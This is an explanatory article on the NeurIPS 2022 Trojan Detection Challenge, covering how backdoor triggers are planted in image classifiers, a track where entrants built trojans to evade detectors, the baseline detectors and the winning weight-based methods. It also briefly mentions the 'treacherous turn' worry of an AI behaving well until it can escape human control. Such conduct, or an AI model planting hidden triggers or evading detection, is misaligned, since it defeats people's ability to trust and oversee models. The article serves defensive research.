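# The NeurIPS 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge: Its Tracks and Results

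## What a trojaned network is and how the challenge was set up

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a 2022 competition at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The organisers played the role of an attacker and planted hidden behaviour in some of a set of small image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into categories. Entrants competed to identify the tampered networks and work out what the hidden behaviour did. In one track, they built tampered networks themselves and tried to get them past existing detection methods. A final round tested the entrants' detectors on networks made with one of the best of these evasive entries. On the competition's own networks, the published detectors that the organisers ran for comparison did poorly, while the best entrants' detectors were close to perfect. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023),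 an overview that the organisers wrote with members of winning teams, gives the fullest account.

### Triggers and target labels

A trojaned network that reads handwritten digits might be about as accurate on ordinary test images as any other network of its kind. But whoever trained it also trained it to output 8 whenever a small patch of black and white squares appears at a certain place in the image, whatever digit the image shows.

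That hidden behaviour is a trojan (many papers call it a backdoor), and a network that has one is a trojaned network. A clean network was trained without a trojan. The patch is the trigger, the set of pixels it covers is the trigger mask, and 8 is the target label, the class that the network outputs whenever the trigger is present. The attack success rate measures how well a trojan works. It is the share of test images that the network assigns to the target label when every image has the trigger added. A clean digit classifier would score roughly 10% for the label 8, because about a tenth of the digits are 8s, and a working trojan scores close to 100%.

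An attacker can plant a trojan by poisoning a dataset that someone else will train on, adding images that carry the trigger and the wrong label. The attacker can also train the network themselves and upload it to a model-sharing library such as Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub, where others download it unaware of the trojan. The organisers explain on the competition's website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), that they chose the model-sharing setting because it gives the attacker more control over the trojan.

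Testing a downloaded network on ordinary images does not reveal a trojan, because the network behaves normally on them. Trying random triggers sometimes works, since the organisers found that random patterns quite often activate a trojan that was not trained to ignore them. They trained their own trojans to respond narrowly to the exact trigger, which leaves random guessing little chance of success. A patch of five by five black or white pixels already allows 2²⁵, or about 34 million, patterns, before counting the possible positions and patch sizes. A detector therefore has to find some other sign, for instance by using an optimisation algorithm to search for a pattern that forces one label, or by learning from examples how trojaned and clean networks differ.

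### Why the difficulty of detection was an open question in 2022

Researchers had published many defences by then, including some that check each incoming image and others that search the training data for tampered examples. The challenge concerned what Mazeika and colleagues call model-level detection, in which the defender examines the finished network, may run it on ordinary images, and has no image that contains the trigger. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had started TrojAI, a competition on this problem, in 2019.

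The usual score for such a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The detector gives every network a number, higher for more suspicious, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher number than a randomly chosen clean one:

AUROC = P(score of a trojaned network > score of a clean network), with ties counting half.

A detector that guesses gets 50%, and one that ranks every trojaned network above every clean one gets 100%. The measure depends only on ranking, so even with a detector that gets 100%, the user must still choose the score at which a network counts as trojaned.

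Recent detectors had in many cases exceeded 90% AUROC on existing attacks, according to Mazeika and colleagues, who cite a 2022 detector by Liu and colleagues for trojans in language models. Few researchers, though, had studied trojans designed to evade detection. Also in 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors argued in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker could build trojans that no practical test would find. The challenge's organisers described that result as holding in simple cases. Neither the detector results nor the theoretical argument covered an attacker who tries to hide a trojan in an ordinary deep network, which was the case the organisers wanted to test.

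The organizers also had a longer-term reason for running the challenge. Its website describes trojans as the closest modern analogue of a "treacherous turn", in which a future AI system behaves well until it has enough leverage to escape human control. The analogy is loose, because someone inserts a trojan on purpose, whereas the worry with treacherous turns is deception that nobody put there.

### Rounds, tracks and timetable

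Four tracks made up the Primary Round.

- In the Trojan Detection Track, entrants received a mixture of trojaned and clean networks and had to score each one for how likely it was to contain a trojan. The organisers ranked entries by AUROC.
- In the Target Label Prediction Track every network was trojaned, and the task was to name the target label. Accuracy decided the ranking.
- In the Trigger Synthesis Track every network had a patch trigger, and entrants had to mark the pixels that it covered. The measure was intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true masks divided by the area they cover together.
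- The Evasive Trojans Track put entrants in the attacker's place. They received clean networks and 200 specifications, each with a trigger and a target label, and trained 200 trojaned networks to match. The organisers' server then ran a fixed set of detectors on them and recorded the highest AUROC that any of these detectors reached. Here a low score was good.

The organisers treated target label prediction and trigger synthesis as two halves of one Trojan Analysis Track, so their website lists three main tracks while the overview paper lists four. The fifth track, the Final Round, repeated the detection task on new networks, which the organisers trained with one of the top three methods from the Evasive Trojans Track.

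A contest to build hard-to-detect trojans also makes the methods available to attackers. Mazeika and colleagues respond that they expect defenders to catch up with new attacks, as they have before, and that they limited the evasive track to MNIST digit classifiers, which nobody deploys for anything important. They add that if undetectable trojans are possible, defenders are better off knowing it.

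The conference listing, *The Trojan Detection Challenge* by Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, names eleven organisers, mostly from the University of Illinois, the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford and the University of Washington. The overview paper has nineteen authors because the organisers had promised co-authorship to first-place teams, so some of the people who describe the winning methods also devised them. The organisers could not compete.

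The prize pool was $50,000. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* (2022) page, first place was worth $10,000 in detection, $5,000 in each of the other three Primary Round tracks, and $3,000 in the Final Round, with smaller sums for second and third. The organisers also set aside $500 awards for the best method that used fewer than 50 training networks and for the best team among those that had received their $100 grants of computing credit. Mazeika and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, for the prize fund. The FTX Future Fund (2022), another grant-maker, listed $50,000 for the challenge's prizes among its own grants up to mid-June 2022, and neither source explains the difference.

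The validation phase, in which teams developed their methods and could check them against a public leaderboard, opened on 18 July 2022. The test phase, which decided the ranking, opened on 16 October and lasted a week. The Final Round ran from 1 to 4 November, a few days later than planned. The organisers released the final leaderboards on 27 November and, as mmazeika (2022), in *How to join the competition workshop*, announced, discussed the results at an online workshop on 8 December. (The user name is that of Mantas Mazeika, the lead organiser, who ran the competition's forum.)

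Across all tracks, 193 teams joined, and 70 of them made 1,210 submissions, an average of about 17 each.

### The networks

A competition of this kind needs a dataset whose items are themselves neural networks, and the organisers trained thousands. They used four standard collections of images, with a different type of network for different collections:

- MNIST, small grey images of handwritten digits, with convolutional networks of five layers. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image.
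- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with Wide Residual Networks, a larger convolutional design with shortcut connections between layers.
- GTSRB, a German collection of road-sign photographs, with vision transformers, which cut the image into tiles and compute how the tiles relate to one another. The organisers resized these images to 32 by 32 pixels.

They planted two types of trojan. A patch attack has a small rectangular trigger, and its model is BadNets, an attack that Gu and colleagues published in 2017. A blended attack has a faint pattern over the whole image, after a method by Chen and colleagues from the same year. One formula describes both. If x is the original image, t the trigger pattern and m a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, the triggered image is

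x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t.

For a patch attack, m is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 elsewhere, so the patch replaces the pixels beneath it. For a blended attack, m is the same small fraction everywhere, so the pattern appears faintly across the whole image.

The organisers generated every trigger at random. Each pixel of a patch trigger is either 0 or 1, so patches are black and white in the detection and target-label tracks and coloured in the trigger synthesis track, where each colour channel is drawn separately. The size and position of the patch vary between networks. In a blended trigger, each pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1 in each colour channel. Every attack is "all-to-one", meaning that the trigger leads to a single target label from any starting class. The organisers also picked each network's target label at random. They made the trojaned networks resemble clean ones so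 that they would be harder for standard detectors to identify than networks with ordinary trojans.

The sizes of the datasets, from Mazeika and colleagues and from the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, were these:

| Track | Training | Validation | Test | Total | Trojaned networks | Attack types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | Half | Patch and blended, equally |
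| Target Label Prediction | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | All | Patch and blended, equally |
| Trigger Synthesis | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | All | Patch only |
| Final Round (MNIST only) | None | None | 1,000 | 1,000 | Half | Patch and blended, equally |
| Evasive Trojans (MNIST only) | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 | None; each entrant adds 200 | Set by the specifications |

In the three tracks that used all four image collections, a quarter of the networks came from each collection. The detection test set therefore had 250 networks per collection, half of them trojaned. This is a reasonable number for comparing detectors overall, but rather small for judging how a detector does on one type of attack within one collection. For example, there would be about 60 road-sign networks with blended attacks.

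The first four rows add up to 8,000 networks, which take up more than 60 gigabytes. Each network averages about 7.5 megabytes, or nearly two million parameters if each takes the usual four bytes, whereas an MNIST digit image has 784 numbers. Detection is therefore a classification problem with very large inputs and few examples, which is one reason Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that detectors working directly on the parameters did so well.

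The Final Round had no training set. The organisers wanted to evaluate the detectors that teams had already developed, and to see how much performance changed when only the method of planting the trojans changed (mmazeika, 2022, *Final Round Dataset*).

### The rules

Entrants had full access to each network. They downloaded its parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and could run the network on any image they liked or study the weights alone, which is called weight analysis. A defender who can only query a network through an online service has much less information. The organisers also set no limit on the number of clean images. They wrote in the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ* that they did not see such limits as very relevant or realistic, and they let teams combine the datasets of different tracks. However, detectors never received an image with the trigger on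 it.

Teams could not train additional networks from scratch, but they could alter the given networks to get more training examples. The rule was meant to keep the competition fair, since a team with a large computing budget could otherwise have produced as many labelled examples as it wanted. To enforce it, the organisers relied on teams' honesty and read the winners' code, which a team had to hand over to get a prize. In the detection track, the rule left 1,000 labelled networks for detectors that learn from examples. These detectors kept their main advantage, because the organisers had made the training and test networks in the same way, so a detector could learn the kind of trojan it would later have to find.

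The organisers also let teams use statistics of the whole unlabelled validation or test batch. They changed the rules to allow this explicitly in August, after a participant raised the matter on the forum (pavel.pleskov, 2022, *Is training on validation set allowed (pseudo labelling)?*). Teams could, for example, cluster the test networks into groups, or use pseudo-labelling, where a detector labels the test networks it is most sure of and then trains again with these added to its examples. Teams had 1,000 test networks and knew that half were trojaned, which gave them a good deal of information that someone who has downloaded one suspicious network does not have.

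Each team could make five submissions per day on the validation set and five in total on the test set. Over the three months before the test phase, a team could check its work on the validation networks several hundred times, but it had little room to tune a method to the test labels. The test leaderboard was private while the phase was open, and the best of a team's five submissions counted (mmazeika, 2022, *Test phase has started*). When one participant asked for more time on 24 October, the organisers reopened the detection track for a planned six hours, but they withdrew the extension within two hours because other teams objected that it was unfair.

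### The July 2022 loophole

A participant found a loophole in the detection track's validation networks that let them tell trojaned networks from clean ones using a feature unrelated to trojans. On 20 July, two days after the validation phase opened, mmazeika (2022), in *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set*, announced a rule for all tracks against "features that are clearly loopholes" and promised a corrected validation set. The organisers also marked the original dataset, dated 8 July, as deprecated for the same reason on its record page, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022). They did not name the feature in either place.

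The rule gives examples of what it forbids. One is a difference in Python class, the type of software object a network was saved as. Another is a difference in num_batches_tracked, a counter in certain network layers that goes up by one with each batch of training images. If trojaned networks had gone through more training batches than clean ones, the counter alone would separate the two groups, but an attacker could easily reset it. The organisers ruled out such discrepancies because they "would be easy to patch". They asked participants to report any others, and they allowed the use of anything derived from the trained parameters.

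This last clause matters for interpreting the results because it defines what was allowed, and several of the best detectors worked on the parameters. However, a regularity in the weights might still be a by-product of how the organisers happened to train their networks, which a different attacker would not reproduce.

The organisers released the new validation set on 25 July, deleted all earlier submissions and reset the leaderboard. Only the detection track had been affected, and its test set was not released until October. MNTD, a baseline detector, had an AUROC 9 points lower on the new validation set than on the old one. After some tests, the organisers attributed the drop to the random choice of triggers and target labels, which vary widely, and said that the ranking of methods should not change much. If they were right, a detector's AUROC can differ by 9 points between two sets of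 1,000 networks generated in the same way.

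## How the baseline detectors work

The organisers ran three published detectors for comparison: Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge website, they chose these because all three are well known and each takes a distinct approach. Neural Cleanse and ABS use trigger inversion (also called backdoor scanning), which means searching by optimisation for an input pattern that forces a network to output a given label. They need only the suspect network and some clean images. MNTD is a meta-network, a classifier whose input is another network, and it has to learn from a collection of networks already labelled as trojaned or clean.

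### Neural Cleanse

Making a clean digit classifier output 8 for every image requires changing many pixels, because one pattern has to override 3s, 4s and 7s. In a trojaned network with the target label 8, a small patch, the trigger, is enough. The smallest pattern that sends every image to the target label is therefore no larger than the trigger, while the smallest patterns for the other labels should be much larger.

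Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, search for this smallest pattern separately for each label. They describe a candidate trigger by a mask m and a pattern t, which turn an image x into (1 − m) · x + m · t, as in the formula for the competition's own triggers. For a label y, an optimisation algorithm then finds the m and t that minimise

loss(f((1 − m) · x + m · t), y) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images x. The loss is small when the network f confidently outputs y for the altered images. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels that the pattern covers, and λ sets how much that size counts. The algorithm adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still end up with the label y. Mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, since gradient descent has to change them a little at a time.

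The result is one mask per label, and an outlier test compares their sizes. It takes the median size, then each label's distance from that median, and then the median of those distances, which statisticians call the median absolute deviation (MAD). Each label gets an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD).

If the sizes follow a normal distribution, the constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. Wang and colleagues flag a label when its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. For example, if the median mask covered 60 pixels and the MAD were 10, a label with a 12-pixel mask would have an index of 48 / 14.8, or about 3.2, and they would flag it as the target of a trojan.

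Wang and colleagues tried this on six trojaned networks and their clean counterparts. The trojaned networks all had an index above 3, and the clean ones were all below 2. In four of the six, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering about 1% of the image. On the digit classifier, the search found the trigger's correct location but recovered a mask of size 12, while the true one had 16 pixels. The other two were face-recognition networks with a different kind of trojan. For these, the recovered pattern was elsewhere in the image and 6 to 11 times smaller than the real trigger, but it still set off the trojan.

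Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger working on images of every class, on most labels being free of trojans, and on the trigger being small. The competition's all-to-one trojans meet the first two conditions, but blended triggers may not meet the third. A patch of five by five pixels has a mask size of 25, whereas a pattern blended at 10% strength over a 28 by 28 digit image has a mask size of 78, which may not be small compared with the masks for the untouched labels. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) reports the same weakness in a later test with ordinary trojans. The samples were small, but Neural Cleanse caught all ten networks with patch trojans in one group and only five of ten with blended ones, and it wrongly flagged three of ten clean networks.

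The competition's trojans were probably also hard for Neural Cleanse to detect because they are so specific to their triggers. A search that recovers 12 of 16 trigger pixels succeeds only if the trojan responds to an incomplete trigger. The organisers trained their networks to behave normally when the trigger is wrong, so a nearly correct trigger does little to guide the search.

### ABS

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) lists several faults in Neural Cleanse. It can find a natural feature instead of the trigger. On one CIFAR-10 network with the target label "airplane", the search found the trigger in about 60% of runs and something like a wing in the rest. It also did badly with large triggers. For one type of trojaned network, it caught every network when the trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of them at 6%, and none above that. It also needed many clean images, which was no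 handicap under the competition's rules. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the wing failure in particular is plausible for any search that uses only a network's inputs and outputs.

Their alternative examines single neurons, the internal units of a network. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before it. Liu and colleagues argue that when a network trains on triggered images, the trigger becomes a strong feature of the target label, and one or a few neurons come to represent it. When a compromised neuron's activation is in a certain range, the network outputs the target label for almost any image. The name ABS stands for artificial brain stimulation, after the medical practice of applying a current to brain cells and observing the effect.

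1. Run the network on a clean image. Then vary the activation of one neuron while holding the others in its layer fixed, and record how the output for each label changes. In an illustration that Liu and colleagues give, the neuron is at 20 on a normal image, and the output for "car" has a sharp peak when the neuron is near 70.
2. For each neuron and label, take the largest rise in that label's output, and keep the smallest such rise over all the images, since a trigger has to work on any image. Score the neuron by the gap between the label that rises most and the runner-up, because neurons for ordinary features often raise several labels together. Keep the ten neurons with the highest scores.
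3. For each of these neurons, use gradient descent to find a mask and pattern that raise its activation, leave the rest of its layer as it was, and cover few pixels.
4. Add the pattern to clean images that the search did not use, and measure the share that the network assigns to the suspected label. If this share is unusually high compared with the results for 100 randomly chosen neurons, the network counts as trojaned.

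The trigger search removes false candidates because most ordinary neurons respond to the same parts of an image as many other neurons do, so no pattern can change the activation of just one of them. A compromised neuron is more independent of its neighbours.

Step 1 could in principle compute the curves exactly. Liu and colleagues work with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the curves consist of straight segments. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of layers, so ABS instead samples activation values and adds more samples where a curve bends.

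Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks, using one clean image per label. The triggers it built for trojaned networks worked on at least 77% of images, and usually on all of them. Rates for clean networks were usually much lower, but a few clean CIFAR-10 networks reached 80%, with patterns that resembled deer antlers. Most deer photographs in CIFAR-10 show antlers, and these networks associated antlers with deer so strongly that the pattern worked much like a trojan trigger.

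ABS depends on a single neuron being able to raise the target label, and Liu and colleagues say this assumption may fail for more advanced attacks. It may well fail for the competition's trojans. The organisers made each one by starting from a clean network's weights and training further, with penalties for departing from how clean networks look. One neuron with an outsized effect on one label would be a conspicuous departure, so the training may have spread the trojan over many neurons. Liu and colleagues also tested ABS only on convolutional networks, while the competition's road-sign classifiers are vision transformers, which usually use an activation function that is smoother than ReLU and can go below zero.

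### MNTD

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) trains a classifier to tell trojaned networks from clean ones, without relying on a theory of what a trojan looks like inside a network. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), the defender first creates the training examples, which are 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 trojaned ones with randomly drawn triggers, transparencies and target labels. In the competition, the organisers' labelled training networks served as the examples.

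The detector never reads a network's weights. It represents the network by its outputs on a few images, called queries. With ten queries and ten classes, this gives a list of 100 numbers,

R(f) = [f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(x₁₀)],

and a small two-layer classifier, META, turns the list into a score for how likely the network f is to be trojaned. Random queries work to some extent, but trojaned networks behave like clean ones on most inputs, so many of the numbers are uninformative. Xu and colleagues therefore train the queries and the classifier together:

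minimise Σᵢ L(META(R(fᵢ); θ), bᵢ) over the queries x₁, …, x₁₀ and the classifier's parameters θ.

Here bᵢ is 1 if the training network fᵢ is trojaned and 0 if it is clean, and L is the usual classification loss. The queries start as random noise. Every step from query to score is differentiable, so the training algorithm can adjust each pixel of a query to reduce the loss. The training networks do not change. To test a new network, the defender runs it on the finished queries and passes the outputs to META. This works even if the network is only available through an online service.

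In tests by Xu and colleagues, MNTD averaged an AUROC of 97% across image, speech, text and tabular tasks. It scored above 99% on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it scored 92% for patch triggers and 95% for blended ones.

MNTD needs trojaned networks to give different outputs from clean ones on some fixed set of inputs, and the difference has to be consistent from one network to the next. The organisers' training worked directly against this by keeping trojaned networks similar to clean ones and by teaching them to ignore patterns other than the exact trigger. MNTD also needs training networks that resemble the ones it will later classify, and the competition provided them. The amount of training data was probably not the problem either, since the detection track had 125 trojaned and 125 clean training networks per image collection, and Xu and colleagues report good results with 128 of each.

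### The two simple detectors in the Evasive Trojans Track

In the Evasive Trojans Track, the server ran MNTD and two much simpler detectors from the organisers' companion paper on evasive trojans. The two simpler detectors need no training.

The specificity-based detector uses the fact that random patterns often activate an ordinary trojan. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge website, it adds random triggers to ordinary images, runs the network on them and averages the predicted probabilities over the images. It then computes the entropy of this average, −Σ p · ln p over the classes, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread and low when they are concentrated on one class. The detection score is the negative of the entropy, so a higher score is more suspicious.

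If random triggers do not change a clean digit classifier's predictions, its average prediction is about 10% for each digit, with an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30. If half of the random triggers activate a trojan with the target label 8, the average is 55% for 8 and 5% for each other digit, and the entropy drops to 1.68. The detector misses a trojan that random patterns do not activate, and it would also flag a clean network that classifies every disturbed image as an 8.

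The accuracy-based detector uses a network's accuracy on ordinary images to predict whether it contains a trojan. This can work only if planting a trojan lowers that accuracy, and the drop is usually small. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the trojaned digit classifier was 98.54% accurate and its clean counterpart 98.88%, a difference of 34 images out of 10,000. The largest gap among their four tasks was 2.6 points, for a face-recognition network. A gap of a third of a point helps only if the accuracies of clean networks differ by less than that, which is more likely when the same people train all of them with the same recipe, as the organisers did.

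### Adapting the baselines to the competition

MNTD outputs a single score, so the organisers modified it for two tracks. It outputs one of several classes for target label prediction and the coordinates of a box for trigger synthesis, where a box is sufficient because every trigger mask is a rectangle. Neural Cleanse and ABS already produce a suspected label and a mask, and Mazeika and colleagues write that these two "require no modification". The organisers left ABS out of trigger synthesis because its inventors had designed it mainly for detection.

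In October 2022, the organisers explained on the forum how they had changed the detectors' code. Neural Cleanse was available in TensorFlow, a programming library, and they wrote their own version in another library, PyTorch. ABS had a PyTorch version, but it ran only on certain architectures, so they adapted it to the competition's networks. The process was simpler for MNTD. In *my baseline score < leaderboard baseline score*, ildefons (2022) asked why the public code scored lower than the leaderboard entry. The answer was that the leaderboard version had trained on all the labelled networks instead of 80% of them.

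During the validation phase, entrants could see only MNTD's score on the leaderboard. After the test phase closed, the organisers announced that many teams had beaten "state-of-the-art baselines", and a participant asked which ones they meant. In *Primary Round Concluded*, mmazeika (2022) named Neural Cleanse and ABS, and justified the label by saying that they typically came within 10% AUROC of MNTD in preliminary experiments. He added that the organisers planned to ask the detectors' original authors whether the new implementations were correct. In *Baseline scores*, a thread started by the same participant (amsqr, 2022), mmazeika wrote that both detectors would be on the leaderboards before the public release, but they were not. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Test Leaderboards Released & Workshop Schedule* said they would be added in the following days and described their performance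 as similar to MNTD's. The overview paper gives their scores but does not say whether the original authors checked the code.

The argument from MNTD's score is weak. It supports calling Neural Cleanse and ABS strong only if MNTD was strong on these networks, but MNTD's final AUROC in the detection track was 63%, compared with 97% in its own paper. The final scores roughly support the forum remark for detection, where Neural Cleanse scored 10 points above MNTD and ABS was level with it. For target labels, Neural Cleanse was about twice as accurate as MNTD.

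Low scores could come from harder trojans or from faulty or badly tuned reimplementations of the detectors. The organisers say on the website that, in extensive experiments, baseline detectors did substantially worse on their modified trojans than on ordinary ones, which suggests that the trojans were the cause. Neural Cleanse, though, is known to be risky to reimplement. Xu and colleagues also wrote their own version and tested it on ordinary trojans that nobody had tried to hide. It reached about 90% AUROC on MNIST but was close to chance on CIFAR-10, with 54% for patch trojans and 57% for blended ones. MNTD's low score is more likely to reflect the method fairly, because three of its inventors (Xiaojun Xu, Huichen Li and Bo Li) were among the organisers.

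Mazeika and colleagues call the three baselines "some of the strongest and most well-known current detectors". They are well known, but whether they were among the strongest is less clear. All three date from 2019, and newer trigger-inversion methods such as K-Arm (2021) and PixelBackdoor (2022) were available by the time of the competition. The organisers did not run these two as baselines, but one team combined them to take second place in both target label prediction and trigger synthesis.

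## The Trojan Detection Track: telling trojaned networks from clean ones

The Trojan Detection Track offered the largest first prize in the competition and attracted the most participants. A list of past competitions on the page of a 2023 successor, *Trojan Detection Track (Large Model Subtrack)*, shows 175 participants for this track and no more than 72 for any other Primary Round track. Each team had 1,000 labelled networks to learn from and had to score 1,000 unlabelled test networks, half of which were trojaned.

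The organisers ranked the teams by AUROC. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge website, the area under the precision-recall curve would have settled ties. The site also lists the false-positive rate at 95% recall, the share of clean networks that a detector wrongly flags when its cut-off is low enough to catch 95% of the trojaned ones.

### Results

Mazeika and colleagues report the following scores for the three best teams and the three baseline detectors. The last column is calculated from these scores.

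| Detector | Type | AUROC (%) | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exness | Team | 99.98 | 50 |
| QCRI | Team | 99.96 | 100 |
| HRI | Team | 99.5 | 1,250 |
| Neural Cleanse | Baseline | 73.7 | 65,750 |
| MNTD | Baseline | 63.4 | 91,500 |
| ABS | Baseline | 62.9 | 92,750 |

With 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, there are 500 × 500 = 250,000 ways to pick one of each. A pair is in the wrong order if the clean network has the higher score. An AUROC of 99.98% means that 0.02% of the pairs, or about 50, are in the wrong order.

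Those 50 pairs could all come from one trojaned network that the detector ranked below 50 clean ones, or from a few networks of each kind that overlap in the middle of the ranking. Either way, the best cut-off, chosen with the true labels known, would misclassify at most nine of the 1,000 networks.

The gap between Exness and QCRI is also about 50 pairs, which a single badly ranked network could explain. That gap decided the prize, but it is not evidence that Exness had the better detector. HRI's 1,250 misranked pairs could come from as few as three trojaned networks near the bottom of its ranking.

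The pooled AUROC also depends on whether a detector's scores are comparable across the four image collections. The test set had 125 trojaned and 125 clean networks from each collection, so only a quarter of the trojaned-clean pairs (4 × 125 × 125 = 62,500) compare networks from the same collection. The rest compare, for example, a trojaned digit classifier with a clean road-sign classifier. Neural Cleanse's scores are not guaranteed to be comparable, because its anomaly index comes from an outlier test over 10 labels for a digit classifier and 100 for a CIFAR-100 network. If the organisers did not put the baselines' scores on a common scale, some of the baselines' errors may come from this mismatch rather than from poor detection within a collection. The mismatch could hardly explain a gap of 26 points or more, but it is a reason to treat the exact baseline scores with caution.

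Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan's success in evading existing detectors "is not a strong assurance of evasiveness against all possible detectors". The results support this only for the organisers' own trojans, because the winners' detectors had learned from labelled examples of the same kind.

Labelled examples cannot be the whole explanation, though. MNTD, which learns to classify networks from their outputs on a few chosen images, was trained on the same labelled networks the teams had and still scored only 63.4%. The teams also had three months to work and a validation leaderboard, and most of the winners used different methods for different image collections. But the largest difference between MNTD and the Exness entry was probably that Exness used the networks' parameters.

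### The Exness entry

The team from Exness, a trading company, consisted of three employees, Pavel Pleskov, Nikita Benkovich and Roman Smirnov. In an interview that Exness published, *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), Pleskov says they had one day a week for the competition, plus their free time, and ran every experiment on a computer he had built and kept on his balcony. They tried three approaches to the detection task. Each put them ahead on the leaderboard until other teams caught up, and they found the last one shortly before the competition ended.

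Pleskov gives no technical details. The public description of the method is a short passage by Mazeika and colleagues, and it has three steps:

1. Go through the network layer by layer, and compute simple summary statistics of each layer's parameters. A summary statistic is a number that describes a whole set of values, such as the mean, the standard deviation or the largest value.
2. Join the statistics from all layers into one list of numbers, so that each network has a list of the same length.
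3. Use the labelled networks to train simple regressors, which are models that predict a number from a list of inputs. Here the number says how likely it is that the network is trojaned.

Mazeika and colleagues do not specify which statistics or regressors the team used. The MNIST networks, for example, have five layers. If each layer has a set of weights and a set of biases (constants that the layer adds to its results), and the team computed eight statistics for each set, it would have represented each network with 80 numbers.

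This reduction matters because there were only 250 labelled networks per image collection, and each network has far more parameters than that. A classifier given all the parameters can nearly always find some combination that separates the trojaned examples from the clean ones by chance, and that combination will be useless on new networks. This is much less likely with a list of 80 numbers. But the reduction discards almost everything about the network, and it was not obvious in advance that any sign of the trojan would remain. Mazeika and colleagues suggest, based on the success of such methods, that it may be hard to insert a trojan "without leaving a large mark on network parameters".

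They report strong performance for this method on the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks but do not mention the GTSRB road-sign classifiers, the only vision transformers in the competition. The team must still have had something that worked on those classifiers. Random scores would have put about half of the 15,625 pairs within that collection in the wrong order, limiting the team's overall AUROC to about 97%. Even if all 50 of its misordered pairs were road-sign pairs, its AUROC on that collection alone would be 99.7%.

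Trigger inversion is one candidate. Mazeika and colleagues write that the HRI and Exness teams "used trigger inversion as part of their approach", but they are discussing several tracks and do not specify which one they mean. Both teams also placed in target label prediction and trigger synthesis, where searching for the trigger is the natural approach. Exness may also have used trigger inversion on the road-sign networks in the detection track, but it is equally possible that it did not.

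Pleskov also appears to have asked the forum question in August that led the organisers to allow pseudo-labelling explicitly. He does not say in the interview whether his team used the technique, which could have given its regressors up to 1,000 more networks to learn from.

### The QCRI and HRI entries

QCRI, whose initials match those of the Qatar Computing Research Institute, came second in this track with almost the same score as the winner, but there appears to be no public description of how its detector worked. The Trojan Detection Challenge FAQ encouraged teams to publish their methods but did not require it. Only first-place teams gave talks on their methods at the December workshop, according to its programme, NeurIPS's *Descriptions of winning methods* (2022), and QCRI did not win any track.

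Slightly more is known about HRI. It won the target label prediction and trigger synthesis tracks, so its talks covered those, and the remark about trigger inversion is the only public hint about its detection entry.

Two of the three near-perfect detectors have almost no documentation, so the claim that trojans could be detected from the networks' parameters rests on the Exness entry and later work by other researchers.

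### Linear weight classification

Researchers had tried weight analysis before the challenge. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) hypothesised that a trojan leaves a detectable sign in a network's final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each class. They used a statistical test for a single outlier in a small sample to find a class that stood out, and took that class to be the target label. Their method needed no images and very little computation, and they reported 100% detection on datasets that trojan researchers commonly use, in an evaluation with more than 700 networks. Those trojaned networks had not been trained to resemble clean ones, as the organisers' were, so the organisers' networks might still show no simple sign in their weights.

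The most informative later study is *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* by Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024). They worked under a contract with IARPA, the US intelligence research agency behind the TrojAI competition, and tested one method on both the TrojAI networks and the challenge's detection networks. They ask whether the weights of trojaned and clean networks are linearly separable. This means treating each network as a point in a space with millions of dimensions, one per parameter, and checking whether a flat surface can divide the trojaned points from the clean ones.

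Huster and colleagues found that the overall size of a network's weights was no better than guessing at telling trojaned image classifiers from clean ones in TrojAI's round 11, because the two groups overlapped so much. A trojaned network might be expected to have unusually large weights, since it has to react strongly to a small trigger. When they instead gave a standard classifier the size of each block of weights separately, it was right for 64% of networks it had not seen. The useful information was therefore in how the sizes of the blocks compared with one another. This may be why the Exness team joined the statistics of all layers before training its regressors.

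For their own method, Huster and colleagues train a logistic regression, which computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · T + b)),

where T is the list of a network's parameters, w has one coefficient for each parameter, b is a constant, and p is the predicted probability that the network is trojaned. Training directly on millions of parameters is impractical, so they reduce the list in two steps.

They start with the tensors. A tensor is a block of parameters that belong together, such as the weights of one layer. A single large tensor could crowd out a small but informative one, so they train a separate classifier on each tensor, check it on networks that they left out of the training, and keep the 25 tensors that do best. From these, they select individual parameters. They treat each parameter as if it were a detector in its own right, compute its AUROC, and keep the 1,000 parameters with the largest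 value of

|AUROC − 0.5|.

The absolute value is used because a parameter that is usually lower in trojaned networks is as useful as one that is usually higher. The logistic regression then takes these 1,000 numbers as input.

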